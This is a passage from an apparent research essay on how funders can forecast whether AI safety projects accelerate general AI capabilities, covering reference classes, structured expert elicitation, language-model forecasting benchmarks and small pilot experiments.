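| Scaling laws | Forecasts of AI progress, and models good enough for RLHF | Developers used them to plan much larger models | Yes | Very sure of the effect, but people disagree about whether it was a side effect |
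| Anomaly detection | Warnings about unfamiliar inputs | Detection improved with little change in accuracy | No | Fairly sure |
| Adversarial training | Resistance to attacks, with some loss of accuracy | Image classifiers became less accurate, and some language models improved slightly | No | Fairly sure, though a stricter definition would count the language models |
| Constitutional classifiers | Fewer dangerous answers, at some cost to users | More refusals and higher running costs | No | Unsure, because they are so recent |

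Suppose a funder now receives a proposal for a detector that reads a model's internal activity and warns when the model is being deceptive. Its purpose puts it in a class with the last three rows, which are all safeguards that detect or resist something harmful. None of the three caused spillover, so Laplace's rule gives

(0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20%.

Its method puts it in a class with the first three rows, which all taught people something about how to train models or how they work. All three caused spillover, so the estimate is

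(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%.

Both classes are reasonable, and the table doesn't show which is right. The funder could use all six cases and get 50%, but only because the table happens to include three of each kind. Anyone who already knows the outcomes can also easily define a class to fit the successes or the failures, so reviewers should define the class before they look up what happened.

The selection of cases is an even bigger problem. RLHF and scaling laws are in the table because they became famous, largely for their effect on capabilities. Christiano's team also worked on debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and on breaking tasks into parts that AI systems can solve. These ideas turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Few people mention them in arguments about spillover, although the team pursued them with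 the same goals. If the three positive cases were the only ones among 300 safety projects, the true rate of spillover would be 1%.

The spillover rate also depends on when the cases are counted. At the end of 2021, the table would have had four rows and only one clear case of spillover, scaling laws. In the middle of 2023, it would have been two out of five, because RLHF had been used in ChatGPT but Mamba didn't exist yet. Now it is three out of six. The rate doubled from 25% to 50% in five years, partly because there was more time to find uses for the older research. A recent project without spillover is therefore weaker evidence against spillover than an old one, and the constitutional classifiers have been around for less than two years.

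A better reference class would be drawn from a complete list, such as every safety paper at one major conference in 2020. Researchers could pick 50 at random, trace how developers used them, and do the same for 50 papers not about safety. The result would be less dramatic than the table, but a funder could use it as a starting point without first deciding whether a new proposal is more like RLHF or anomaly detection.

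### Starting from the whole field

Without such a list, a forecaster can start from the total effect of all safety research and divide it among the projects. A forum commenter argued along these lines, estimating that safety work by a tenth of AI researchers would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The commenter was almost certainly Christiano, because a reply credits the commenter with early work on human feedback, and Christiano's post about RLHF makes the same argument more briefly.

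If the field gained 10% more people working directly on capabilities, progress would probably speed up by only about 3%, because researchers often pursue the same ideas and because progress also depends on computing power. Adding the same number of safety researchers should have a smaller effect, since they aren't trying to speed up capabilities.

A similar forum estimate compares this harm with the benefits of safety work. Let *A* be the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, and *B* their effect on capabilities as a share of what they could achieve by working on capabilities directly. Let *C* be how many times worse it is to accelerate capabilities by a month than it is good to accelerate safety by a month. Then

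harm from spillover / benefit of safety work = *A* × *B* × *C*

With *A* between 1% and 10%, *B* at 10% and *C* at 10, the harm is between 1% and 10% of the benefit. Most of the disagreement is about *B*. Some people in AI safety seem to believe that good safety researchers advance capabilities as much as they would if they were trying to, which would make *B* equal to 1 and the harm ten times as large. Others put *B* at 10, which would make the harm at least as large as the benefit.

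The argument's weak point is that it describes an average researcher, while a few projects may account for most of the total effect. By the critic's figures, RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT was worth at least four to eight weeks, so RLHF alone might have used up the roughly five weeks that the 1% allows for a whole decade. By Christiano's figures, RLHF's contribution fits easily within those five weeks. Nobody can therefore be confident about the 1% without taking a side in the dispute over RLHF.

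Christiano's own record also gives some reason to doubt the 1% figure. He guesses that his work at OpenAI accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and a handful of people like that would reach 1%. But his guess includes early training of language models. He thinks the largest acceleration by people who care about safety came from GPT-3, which he leaves out of the 1% because those people meant to advance capabilities. Another forum writer objects to such exclusions. If their role in founding OpenAI and Anthropic also counts, safety-minded people may have caused a large share of the past decade's progress.

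A funder assessing a research proposal can usually ignore the founding of companies, since the grant won't pay for that. For an ordinary proposal, the argument from the whole field is then a better starting point than the table of famous cases, because it also covers forgotten projects. A proposal that could change how developers train or design their models deserves a higher estimate, but six cases aren't enough to show how much higher. Specialists who can judge how close other groups are to the same idea are most likely to know.

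## Asking experts

A specialist may know that a rival group is a month away from the same idea, or that somebody tried the method two years ago and gave up. Proposals and papers contain little of this, so a funder has to ask. The answers are easier to use if the experts all estimate the same quantity and write down their numbers before hearing anyone else's.

### Five opinions on interpretability

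The people whom Hobbhahn and Chan asked about publishing interpretability research gave opinions rather than numbers.

One of them, who signed only as "Richard", would publish almost all of it. He thinks people in AI safety have bigger things to worry about, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI companies. He suspects the objections rest more on moral rules than on likely consequences.

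Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also wants a large field that publishes its work, and he considers "do no harm" an unrealistic standard. He worries about results that directly help capabilities researchers, as the work on induction heads did, but thinks indirect effects are too hard to trace and that trying to trace them leaves people paralysed. He thinks choosing the right project matters more than deciding whether to publish, because research that would do harm once published is mostly not worth doing.

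Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, agrees that avoiding such work is often better, and adds that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the results. He also points out that techniques that make networks easier to interpret usually make them less capable, and he thinks the case for publishing those techniques is especially good.

Lucius, who doubts that anyone can foresee which insights will favour safety, wants researchers to get used to confidentiality agreements, even ones that rest only on honour, before the field makes a dangerous discovery. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ideally like a large community whose members share findings only with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He has also written that the field is probably not close to such findings, and that secrecy would slow its growth.

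Several of these disagreements are about facts. Casper says that interpretable networks are mostly less capable, while Lucius expects large capability gains once researchers understand networks well. Both may be right, since Casper is describing existing techniques and Lucius is describing future ones. Two other factual questions are how close the field is to a dangerous discovery and how much slower it would move under secrecy.

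Other disagreements are about values, so a better forecast can't settle them. A commenter below the post quoted someone who would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for good, widely used tools for looking inside models. Another person could agree that the tools would speed up capabilities by exactly six months and still refuse. People also differ on whether researchers have a special duty not to contribute to harm, even when their contribution is tiny.

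None of the five gave a probability, so nobody can check later who was right, and Hobbhahn and Chan found the opinions hard to combine. Two commenters came closer to a forecast when they argued about whether the writings of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, help engineers build better models. They imagined asking good engineers for their ten most useful readings. One put the odds at about four to one against any interpretability piece by Olah being among the ten most often named, which gives him about a 20% chance. The other wouldn't bet on Olah at even odds but would at two to one, which implies a chance between 33% and 50%. They therefore disagreed less than they appeared to.

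### A structured elicitation

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a procedure for getting such numbers from a group. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's reasons in between. Unlike many Delphi panels, IDEA panels don't try to reach a consensus.

For a proposed safety method, a funder could use it as follows.

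1. The funder writes questions that a later measurement can settle.
2. Each expert investigates the questions and answers in private, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a percentage for how likely the truth is to lie in that range.
3. The funder converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence and shows everyone the anonymous answers, with the reasons for them.
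4. The experts discuss the reasons, mainly to find new evidence and to discover whether they have understood the question differently.
5. Each expert privately gives a final answer, which may be the same as before.
6. The funder averages the final answers.

A question about spillover might read:

> The team will train two copies of a named model with the same data and compute, one with the proposed method and one without. On 1 June 2028, how many more points will the first copy average on the agreed general benchmarks than the second?

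Suppose an expert's best estimate is 0.5 points, with a range from −1 to 3, and the expert is 60% sure of the range. To turn it into an 80% range, the funder stretches each side by 80/60:

lower end = 0.5 − 1.5 × 80/60 = −1.5

upper end = 0.5 + 2.5 × 80/60 = 3.8

The expert sees the new range before the final round and can change it if it looks wrong.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the procedure on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many coral-eating starfish a survey would find. They ran it over five weeks by email and a conference call. Seventy-six people, randomly assigned to eight groups, answered the first round, and 58 of them also answered the second.

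Of the 44 people who changed any of their best estimates, 36 became more accurate overall. One participant cut a prediction of 60 starfish per two-minute search to 0.6 after looking at the data again. The survey found 0.14. After the discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time, up from 69% before. But the experiment had no control group that revised its answers without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

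Groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 together, so a funder with a small budget may not need a large group. One of the 14 questions never got an answer because the agency that counted stranded turtles changed its methods during the study. A funder whose question depends on a benchmark could have the same problem if the benchmark's owner changes or withdraws it, so the question should specify a fixed version.

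The study also gives little support to the usual ways of choosing experts. Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own knowledge predicted accuracy. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, although the typical man's 80% ranges contained the truth only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the typical woman's. The women's ranges were somewhat wider, which explains part of the difference.

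### Test questions with known answers

Hemming and colleagues counted everyone's answers equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know the limits of their knowledge. In this method, described in *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), experts answer the real questions and about ten test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

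For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. With ten questions, about one truth should fall outside the ranges. If the expert's ranges really are that reliable, the chance of three or more misses is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ − 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 0.07.

The chance of five or more misses is 0.002, so an expert with five misses is almost certainly overconfident. The full accuracy score is a similar probability that also accounts for how often the truth lies above or below the middle estimate. Cooke's method multiplies this score by one that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

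In 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and 2015, only 87 of 320 established specialists had an accuracy score above 0.05. Colson and Cooke also report that experts' rankings of one another follow experience and publications rather than performance, and that general-knowledge questions are no substitute for questions from the field.

It is less clear that a funder should weight experts by their scores. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) set the weights with some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted average beat the equal average in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines accuracy with informativeness, meaning how narrow the estimates are. It won because it was about twice as informative, although its accuracy score was only about three quarters of the equal average's. A funder who mainly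 fears an unpleasant surprise may therefore prefer equal weights, and use the test questions to show experts how overconfident they are.

Researchers have used Cooke's method to help answer a question much like the one about counterfactual acceleration. They asked nine experts what fishing and other benefits of the North American Great Lakes would have been worth if ships had never brought in invasive species. Nobody can observe that, so the 13 test questions were about real quantities, such as the weight of the 2006 commercial fish catch, which the government hadn't yet published. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and only two of the nine received any weight. Their combined estimate of the loss to sport fishing was $106 million a year, with a 5% chance that it exceeded $800 million.

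A funder could likewise ask experts, "If this team never does the research, how many months later will another group publish a method with the same effect?" To test the experts' judgment, the funder could ask about finished projects whose results are still unpublished, such as how many benchmark points a method added. Questions about RLHF, whose results are already known, would only test memory. As with Brier scores, accurate forecasts of ordinary gains are weak evidence that someone can judge rare, very large ones.

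### How well specialists predict research

In most fields, experts have some ability to predict results, but they do worse when the question involves a new setting.

The most encouraging evidence comes from economics. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics to forecast how hard people would work at pressing two keys in turn under 15 different schemes of pay and encouragement. The average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank and citations didn't predict who would do well. As a group, the experts were better than non-experts at forecasting the size of the effects, but no better at ranking the schemes. Specialists may therefore be less useful to a funder for identifying which of 15 proposals has the most spillover than for estimating how large the spillover is.

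That experiment resembles the question about two copies of a model, because both concern the size of one effect that researchers can measure soon. The experiment doesn't involve anyone adopting the result or other groups finding it later.

Other researchers have tested whether experts can predict which published findings will hold up when somebody repeats the study. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, so the price serves as a group forecast. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four such projects, covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. The markets correctly predicted the results for 73% of the findings, and a survey of the same people did so for 66%. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, IDEA groups correctly predicted the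 results for 84% of 25 findings.

Results were worse for early research on COVID-19, which journals hadn't yet reviewed. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared IDEA groups' predictions with 29 new replications. Experienced groups classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that may be due to chance. About two thirds of the claims replicated, so someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have done about as well.

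Replication is easier to forecast than spillover, because forecasters can read the original study and its statistics. Marcoci and colleagues also cite two earlier projects that are more like forecasting spillover. In one, experts predicted the results of 22 tests of whether an established theory would apply in a new context, and both surveys and markets were right only half the time. In the other, highly published biologists predicted whether five mouse experiments would replicate. None of the experiments did, and only 30% of the predictions were correct. Five experiments is a small sample, but the result shows that a whole group of experienced researchers can be too optimistic. Within AI, specialists in language processing who tried to pick the more successful of two research ideas were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

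Grant reviewers, like funders of safety research, work from proposals. In *Big names or big ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer later patents, even after controlling for the applicants' records. This suggests that reviewers have some idea of which projects will succeed. But they were judging what the applicants wanted to achieve, whereas spillover is a side effect. The study also covers only funded projects, because the rejected proposals left no results to compare.

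Experts are probably most useful for the technical parts of a spillover forecast. Colson and Cooke warn that there may be no expertise on outcomes that depend heavily on how people behave. A method's effect on benchmark scores depends mostly on the method, but a developer's decision to adopt it also depends on budgets, rivals and the preferences of a few managers. A panel's estimate of adoption should therefore have a wider range than its estimate of the improvement in scores.

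### What AI experts have estimated so far

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to ask AI experts how much particular safety projects advance capabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning about their familiarity with safety research and their beliefs about AI risk.

The survey closest to this question is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Fifty-three experts rated the areas they knew, judging how far solving an area's problems would reduce severe harm and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to score how promising each area was.

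Research on how models' abilities emerge and grow with scale scored highest. It got full marks for reducing harm, although only three people rated it on that question. This area is close to research on scaling laws. The survey didn't ask about spillover into capabilities, so a funder who followed its ranking would first fund one of the areas with the clearest history of spillover.

A future survey could easily add the question, but it would need a different scale. The experts rated their agreement with a statement, and such an answer can't later be scored against what happened. The response rate is also a concern. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people and 53 responded, and many areas had only three or four ratings.

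Funders may not need a separate survey, since they already send proposals to reviewers. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends modeling peer review on the IDEA protocol. A funder who did so could add two or three questions about spillover to the review form.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging cancels errors that differ from one expert to the next, but it can't remove an error that they share. Suppose each expert's estimate is off by a shared amount *b*, plus an individual error that is typically about *s* in size and has nothing to do with anyone else's. For the average of *n* experts,

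expected squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*.

If *b* is 2 months and *s* is 3 months, one expert has an expected squared error of 4 + 9 = 13, or a typical error of 3.6 months. Averaging nine experts' estimates reduces the expected squared error to 4 + 1 = 5, or a typical error of 2.2 months, and averaging nine hundred would still leave a typical error of about 2 months.

The replication forecasters in Gordon and colleagues' study shared an error of this kind. The average forecast chance of replication was 63% in the markets and 61% in the survey, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Forecasters could earn money in the markets by correcting each other's optimism, but the prices still ended up too high.

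Experts are likely to make similar errors in spillover forecasts because most will recall the same famous cases, such as RLHF. Discussion could make this worse, because each person who mentions RLHF makes it seem more typical. A funder can counter this by giving the whole panel a random sample of past safety projects and their outcomes before the first round.

Researchers who judge their own work have a reason to give a low estimate if a high one would lose them a grant. One such estimate changes the result little. If eight independent reviewers say 18% and the applicant says 0%, the average is still 16%. But if the whole panel works in the same area, everyone has a reason to play down its spillover, and averaging won't remove an error they share. This could easily happen in AI safety, where the people who know a method best are often its inventors. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately invited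 researchers who had led important papers in each area. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but they are unlikely to be neutral. The funder can ask the applicant to explain the method and answer questions, then leave the applicant's own estimate out of the average.

Panel members from rival states may have reasons to misstate their estimates in opposite directions, and averaging cancels these distortions only if they are equally large. Suppose six experts all privately believe that a joint project has a 10% chance of spillover. Three come from the country that is behind and want the project to go ahead, so they say 4%. The other three come from the leading country and want to keep the research at home, so they say 30%. The average is 17%, although all six believe 10%.

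Test questions don't solve this, because a panel member can answer them honestly, earn a high weight and then slant the answer that matters. Anonymity helps experts who want to be honest but fear a colleague or an employer, although it also protects those who want to mislead. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, an IDEA exercise on future developments in biotechnology, kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure wouldn't distort them. The organisers should at least report each country's average separately. If the averages were 4% and 30%, both governments would know that the combined 17% isn't a shared belief.

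Some experts know the answer but can't give their reasons. An engineer may know that a leading developer already uses the proposed method, but have signed a contract that forbids saying so. Letting experts submit anonymous forecasts without reasons would bring some of that knowledge into the average, though it might still break the contract. Asking experts about a method can also spread it, since they have to read about it to judge it, and some may work for companies that could use it. If the method looks risky, the funder should choose the panel as carefully as the first readers in a staged publication.

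## Asking language models

A funder who worries about biased or expensive experts can put the same questions to a language model. A model can assess hundreds of proposals in a day and has no grant at stake. Researchers test a model's accuracy by describing experiments to it and asking it to predict the results. If the experiments have already taken place, they can score the predictions immediately, as long as the model wasn't trained on the results. They therefore often use papers published after the model's knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data ends.

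### Picking the better of two methods

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists in language processing picked the better of two research ideas about as often as they would by chance. Each question in the test states a research goal, such as getting past a chatbot's refusals, and describes two methods. The task is to say which method wins on more of the listed benchmarks.

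Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract methods and results from papers at leading AI conferences. They compared two methods only if the same paper had tested both, because different papers may use different settings. They also dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. This left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers. Every test pair included at least one method from after the model's cut-off.

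Their system searches for older papers on related methods and summarizes them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained further on the 6,000 pairs, then reads the summaries and picks a winner. It was right on 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% with the same search tool, and more advanced models did about as well.

The untrained models may predict a little better than this suggests. Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the two methods in a different order, and counted a model as wrong if its answer changed. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. A model that scored 52% and gave consistent answers to 70% of the questions would have been right on about three quarters of those.

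The comparison with people used 45 difficult pairs on five topics in language processing and 25 researchers, five for each topic. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. The panels' majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). A gap of seven pairs could be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues also took the best researcher on each topic, and together these five scored 60.0%. But they chose those researchers by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates the result. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best scorer would get about 69% right on average. The 60.0% is therefore no evidence that a funder could have found a good forecaster among the 25 researchers.

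The test most relevant to a funder used unpublished ideas. An earlier study had paid researchers to carry out 35 new ideas, about half of them from an AI system, at an average of 103 hours each. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method. Their prediction system was right on 21, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. Accuracy on new proposals will probably be closer to 64% than to 77%.

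Applicants choose how to describe their work, so it also matters whether superficial features of a description affect a model's predictions. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to descriptions of losing methods, and the system's accuracy hardly changed. They then used a language model to suggest features that might bias the system, such as complicated mathematics. Averaged over 289 features, accuracy was 81.3% when the winning method had more of the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. The system was somewhat biased towards these features, but it did much better than chance even in the second case.

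Much smaller models can learn the same skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) took 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, using 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a funder to run on its own computer, was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that also explained its choices scored 71.35%.

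However, the methods in the training and test sets came from the same years and often from the same leaderboards. The 77.1% so far shows that a small model can learn what tends to work on a benchmark, which is easier than predicting what will work next year. Mule and colleagues report that the skill carried over to newer leaderboards in other fields and to pairs that Wen's team had collected.

### Predicting the size of a gain

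*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict how many points a method adds, which a funder can't tell from knowing only which method wins. It used 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, including training small language models from scratch, teaching a model to write code, and making a model produce text faster. The experiments had taken about 172,000 hours of computing time on H100s, a type of AI chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read a description of each proposed change and predicted how much it would improve the score used in that setting.

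Across five of the settings, the rank correlation between predicted and real gains averaged 0.51 without records of earlier experiments in the same setting and 0.77 with them. Records from other settings also helped. In a separate test on five settings where models learn from scratch, they raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

The records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, Wang, Liu and colleagues tried 13 language models, and the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest model without them. A funder who asks a model about spillover should therefore include the results of past safety projects with the question, especially any that measured general capabilities.

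A model that ranks experiments well can still be far off on the size of their effects. For teaching a model to write code, the average error was 6.0 percentage points without records and 4.2 with them. Either error is too large to answer a question about a two-point gain. For mathematics, the error with records was only 0.9 points.

Past results can also mislead. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a change to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. The change had usually helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method that relied on the most similar past experiments predicted an improvement. But the new setting already used an optimizer of that kind, and the change made the model worse. Claude, without any records of past experiments, predicted the loss almost exactly. Spillover could similarly depend on what a developer already uses.

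*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well language models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that people and AI models had proposed while working on four AI research tasks. A model read the task, the earlier experiments in the same attempt with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, then predicted its score.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured each error relative to how much the scores had been changing. If scores moved by an average of four points from one experiment to the next, a prediction that was off by two points had an error of 0.5. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. They estimated this limit by running 24 experiments nine times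 each.

Models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and that limit, which means an error of roughly 0.41. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. The test doesn't include predictions by people, so it can't show whether a funder would do better asking a model or an expert.

This progress is slow compared with progress at choosing experiments, the main result of *TasteVal*. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time that the best human expert took to reach the same score, and that advantage has been doubling about every three months. A model can apparently become much better at choosing experiments and learning from the results without becoming equally good at predicting those results.

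### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the test closest to a funder's daily work. Ten safety researchers rated 135 safety research proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5, using a procedure like the IDEA protocol but with discussions in pairs.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Based on their own ratings, researchers outside that researcher's discussion would have agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

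With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model barely beat chance. Many of the pairs also share a proposal, so luck can affect the scores more. None of the other leading models that Baig and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5, did clearly better than chance.

The human figure of 77% describes clear cases that people had already discussed. Before the discussions, and without any selection for confidence, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% to somebody misreading the proposal.

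An AI model had written each proposal in answer to a question. The researchers and the models both had instructions not to focus on how well it answered, but the models still favoured proposals that fitted the question closely. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared one rose by 17 percentage points. Similarly, an applicant who echoes the wording of a funder's call for proposals might get an undeservedly good assessment from a model.

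Nobody carried out these proposals, so a model could match every researcher's choice and still be wrong about which project would succeed. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests how well models choose between directions in the middle of a task, cites evidence that people's judgements of ideas often reverse once somebody has tried them. The researchers in *TASTE* also didn't rate spillover separately, so someone who gave a proposal 5 might have expected it to advance capabilities a great deal or not at all.

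### Predicting a side effect

The studies test several different skills, and only the one in the last row of the table is a forecast of spillover.

| Skill | Example question | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which method wins | Which of these two defences will block more attacks? | 77% on published pairs and 63.6% on unpublished ones (Wen and colleagues) |
| Predicting the size of an intended gain | How many more attacks will this defence block? | Good rankings when the model has records of similar experiments, but sometimes large errors (Wang, Liu and colleagues) |
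| Judging which proposal is better | Which of these two projects would a safety researcher prefer? | 60% for the best model (Baig and colleagues) |
| Predicting an unintended effect | How much will this defence change the model's scores for mathematics and coding? | None of these studies tests it |

A language model that is good at predicting a method's intended gains may not be good at predicting its side effects. A description of a method usually explains why it should improve its target, and the model can judge whether that explanation is plausible, but the description rarely covers what else the method might do. A model could have correctly predicted that adversarial training would make image classifiers harder to fool without foreseeing how it would affect their accuracy or how it would affect language models.

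There is also some reason for optimism, because anyone who understands why a training method improves coding should have some idea of how it affects mathematics. Mule and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2025) in which a model estimates benchmark scores from a written description. A funder could ask such a model to estimate a general benchmark score with and without the safety method, then subtract. But the errors in both estimates affect the difference. If each estimate is typically off by 3 points and the errors are unrelated, the difference is typically off by 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points.

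A full forecast also has to cover whether developers will take up the research and how soon somebody else would have had the same idea. Two other tests are loosely related to these questions. *TastyBench* has models predict how quickly papers will gather citations, a rough sign of uptake, and finds that leading models are quite bad at it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the work research communities later did. The agents were better at finding the general directions than the concrete approaches that researchers took. If a model could do both, a funder could have it generate a field's likely next papers and check whether the proposed method was among them. A method that appeared often would probably have arrived soon anyway. Because current agents are weaker at finding concrete approaches, a method's absence from the list would be only weak evidence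 that it would not have arrived soon.

### A test made from safety papers

Researchers could test spillover forecasts by adapting the method that Wen's team used:

1. Collect safety papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cut-off and give general benchmark scores for the same AI system with and without the safety method.
2. Write a description of each method that leaves out all results.
3. Ask the model for the expected change in the average general score, and for the probability of a gain of at least two points.
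4. Compare the answers with the published scores, and with a forecaster who gives every method the same probability.

Wen and colleagues excluded ties, but a test of spillover has to include them, because many safety methods probably make no real difference to general capabilities. Simple accuracy is useless for the same reason. If only 10 of 200 methods raise the general score by two points, a model that always answers "no gain" is right 95% of the time. Brier scores are more informative. Giving every method a 5% chance of a gain scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so a model shows skill only if it scores lower than that.

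An easier version of the test would ask a language model which of two safety methods from the same paper leaves the system better at general tasks. This would work even if real gains were rare, since one of the two methods usually does at least slightly better. A model that passed could help a funder choose between two ways of solving the same problem, but it might still be unable to predict whether either one causes spillover.

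A bigger problem is that papers with capability scores are not a representative sample of safety research. Researchers often include these scores to show that their method doesn't reduce capabilities. If it reduces them a lot, they may leave the scores out or never publish. If it makes the system much more capable, they may present it as a better way to train models, and a search for safety papers would miss it. The sample would then lack many of the cases that matter most to a forecaster.

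Suppose that 100 of 1,000 safety projects produce a method that raises general scores by at least two points. Researchers present 50 of these as capabilities research. Of the other 50, 20 report general scores, as do 380 of the 900 projects without such a gain. A test set of the safety papers that report general scores then has 400 papers, of which 20, or 5%, show a gain. A model that learned to predict 5% would look perfectly calibrated on this test, but the true rate among the projects is 10%.

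Funders are in a good position to fix this because they have the original proposals. They could draw a random sample of funded projects, regardless of what was later published, and have someone test each method on the same AI system and benchmarks. The proposals would also predate the results, so their wording couldn't reveal the outcome. At 103 hours per idea, as in the study of unpublished ideas, 50 projects would take more than 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. AI agents that run experiments could probably reduce that a lot. But if 10% of the methods improved capabilities, the sample would contain only about five real gains, which is enough to identify a very bad forecaster but not to rank two decent ones.

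A model that did well on such a test could itself cause spillover. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system to improve AI that generates research ideas, and Wang, Liu and colleagues present better prediction as a step toward self-improving AI. Anyone who could predict which safety methods also raise general scores could search for those methods. A funder who builds such a forecaster therefore has a reason to keep it private. A model as small as the one Mule's team trained would let the funder do that without sending proposals to an AI company.

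## Measuring a small version first

A pilot measurement on a small model takes more work than asking an expert or a language model for a forecast, but it produces evidence about the method. A funder could pay for one with a small first grant before deciding whether to fund the full project.

### How a pilot works

In a pilot, a team measures both safety and general capabilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to do. In 2022 they suggested measuring general capabilities by accuracy on ImageNet or rewards in Atari games. For a chatbot, the team would now use tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

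Suppose a team wants to train chatbots to admit when they don't know something. Its pilot could go as follows:

1. The team chooses a small open model that has room to improve on the safety metric.
2. It writes down which benchmarks it will use, how many times it will train the model, and how large a gain in the average general score will count as spillover.
3. It trains several copies with the method and several without it, giving the second group the same amount of ordinary training.
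4. It tests all the copies on the same questions.
5. It reports the average difference for safety and for general capabilities, with a margin of error for each.

A model's starting score affects whether it is suitable for a small test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) paired a model with a safety benchmark only if the model initially scored between 5% and 90%. A model near the top has little room to improve, and one near zero may lack the ability to do the task at all.

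The second step prevents false alarms. If a team runs ten unrelated benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The step also stops a team that hopes for no spillover from picking the benchmark that shows none.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design by Kaplan with some further safeguards. Kaplan wanted to know whether ways of running models more cheaply make their output worse, which is also a question about side effects. One safeguard is to compare a model with itself. Any difference must be noise, so this shows how much results vary by chance. Another is to include a change with a known effect, because a test that misses it is too weak to detect an unknown one.

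Kaplan also fixed equivalence bounds in advance, which set the largest difference that counts as practically none. Suppose the bound is one point. If the 95% range for the gain in general capabilities runs from −0.3 to 0.7 points, the team can say that spillover on this model is negligible. If it runs from −2 to 3, the team has found no clear gain but can't rule out a large one.

### Seeing a one-point gain

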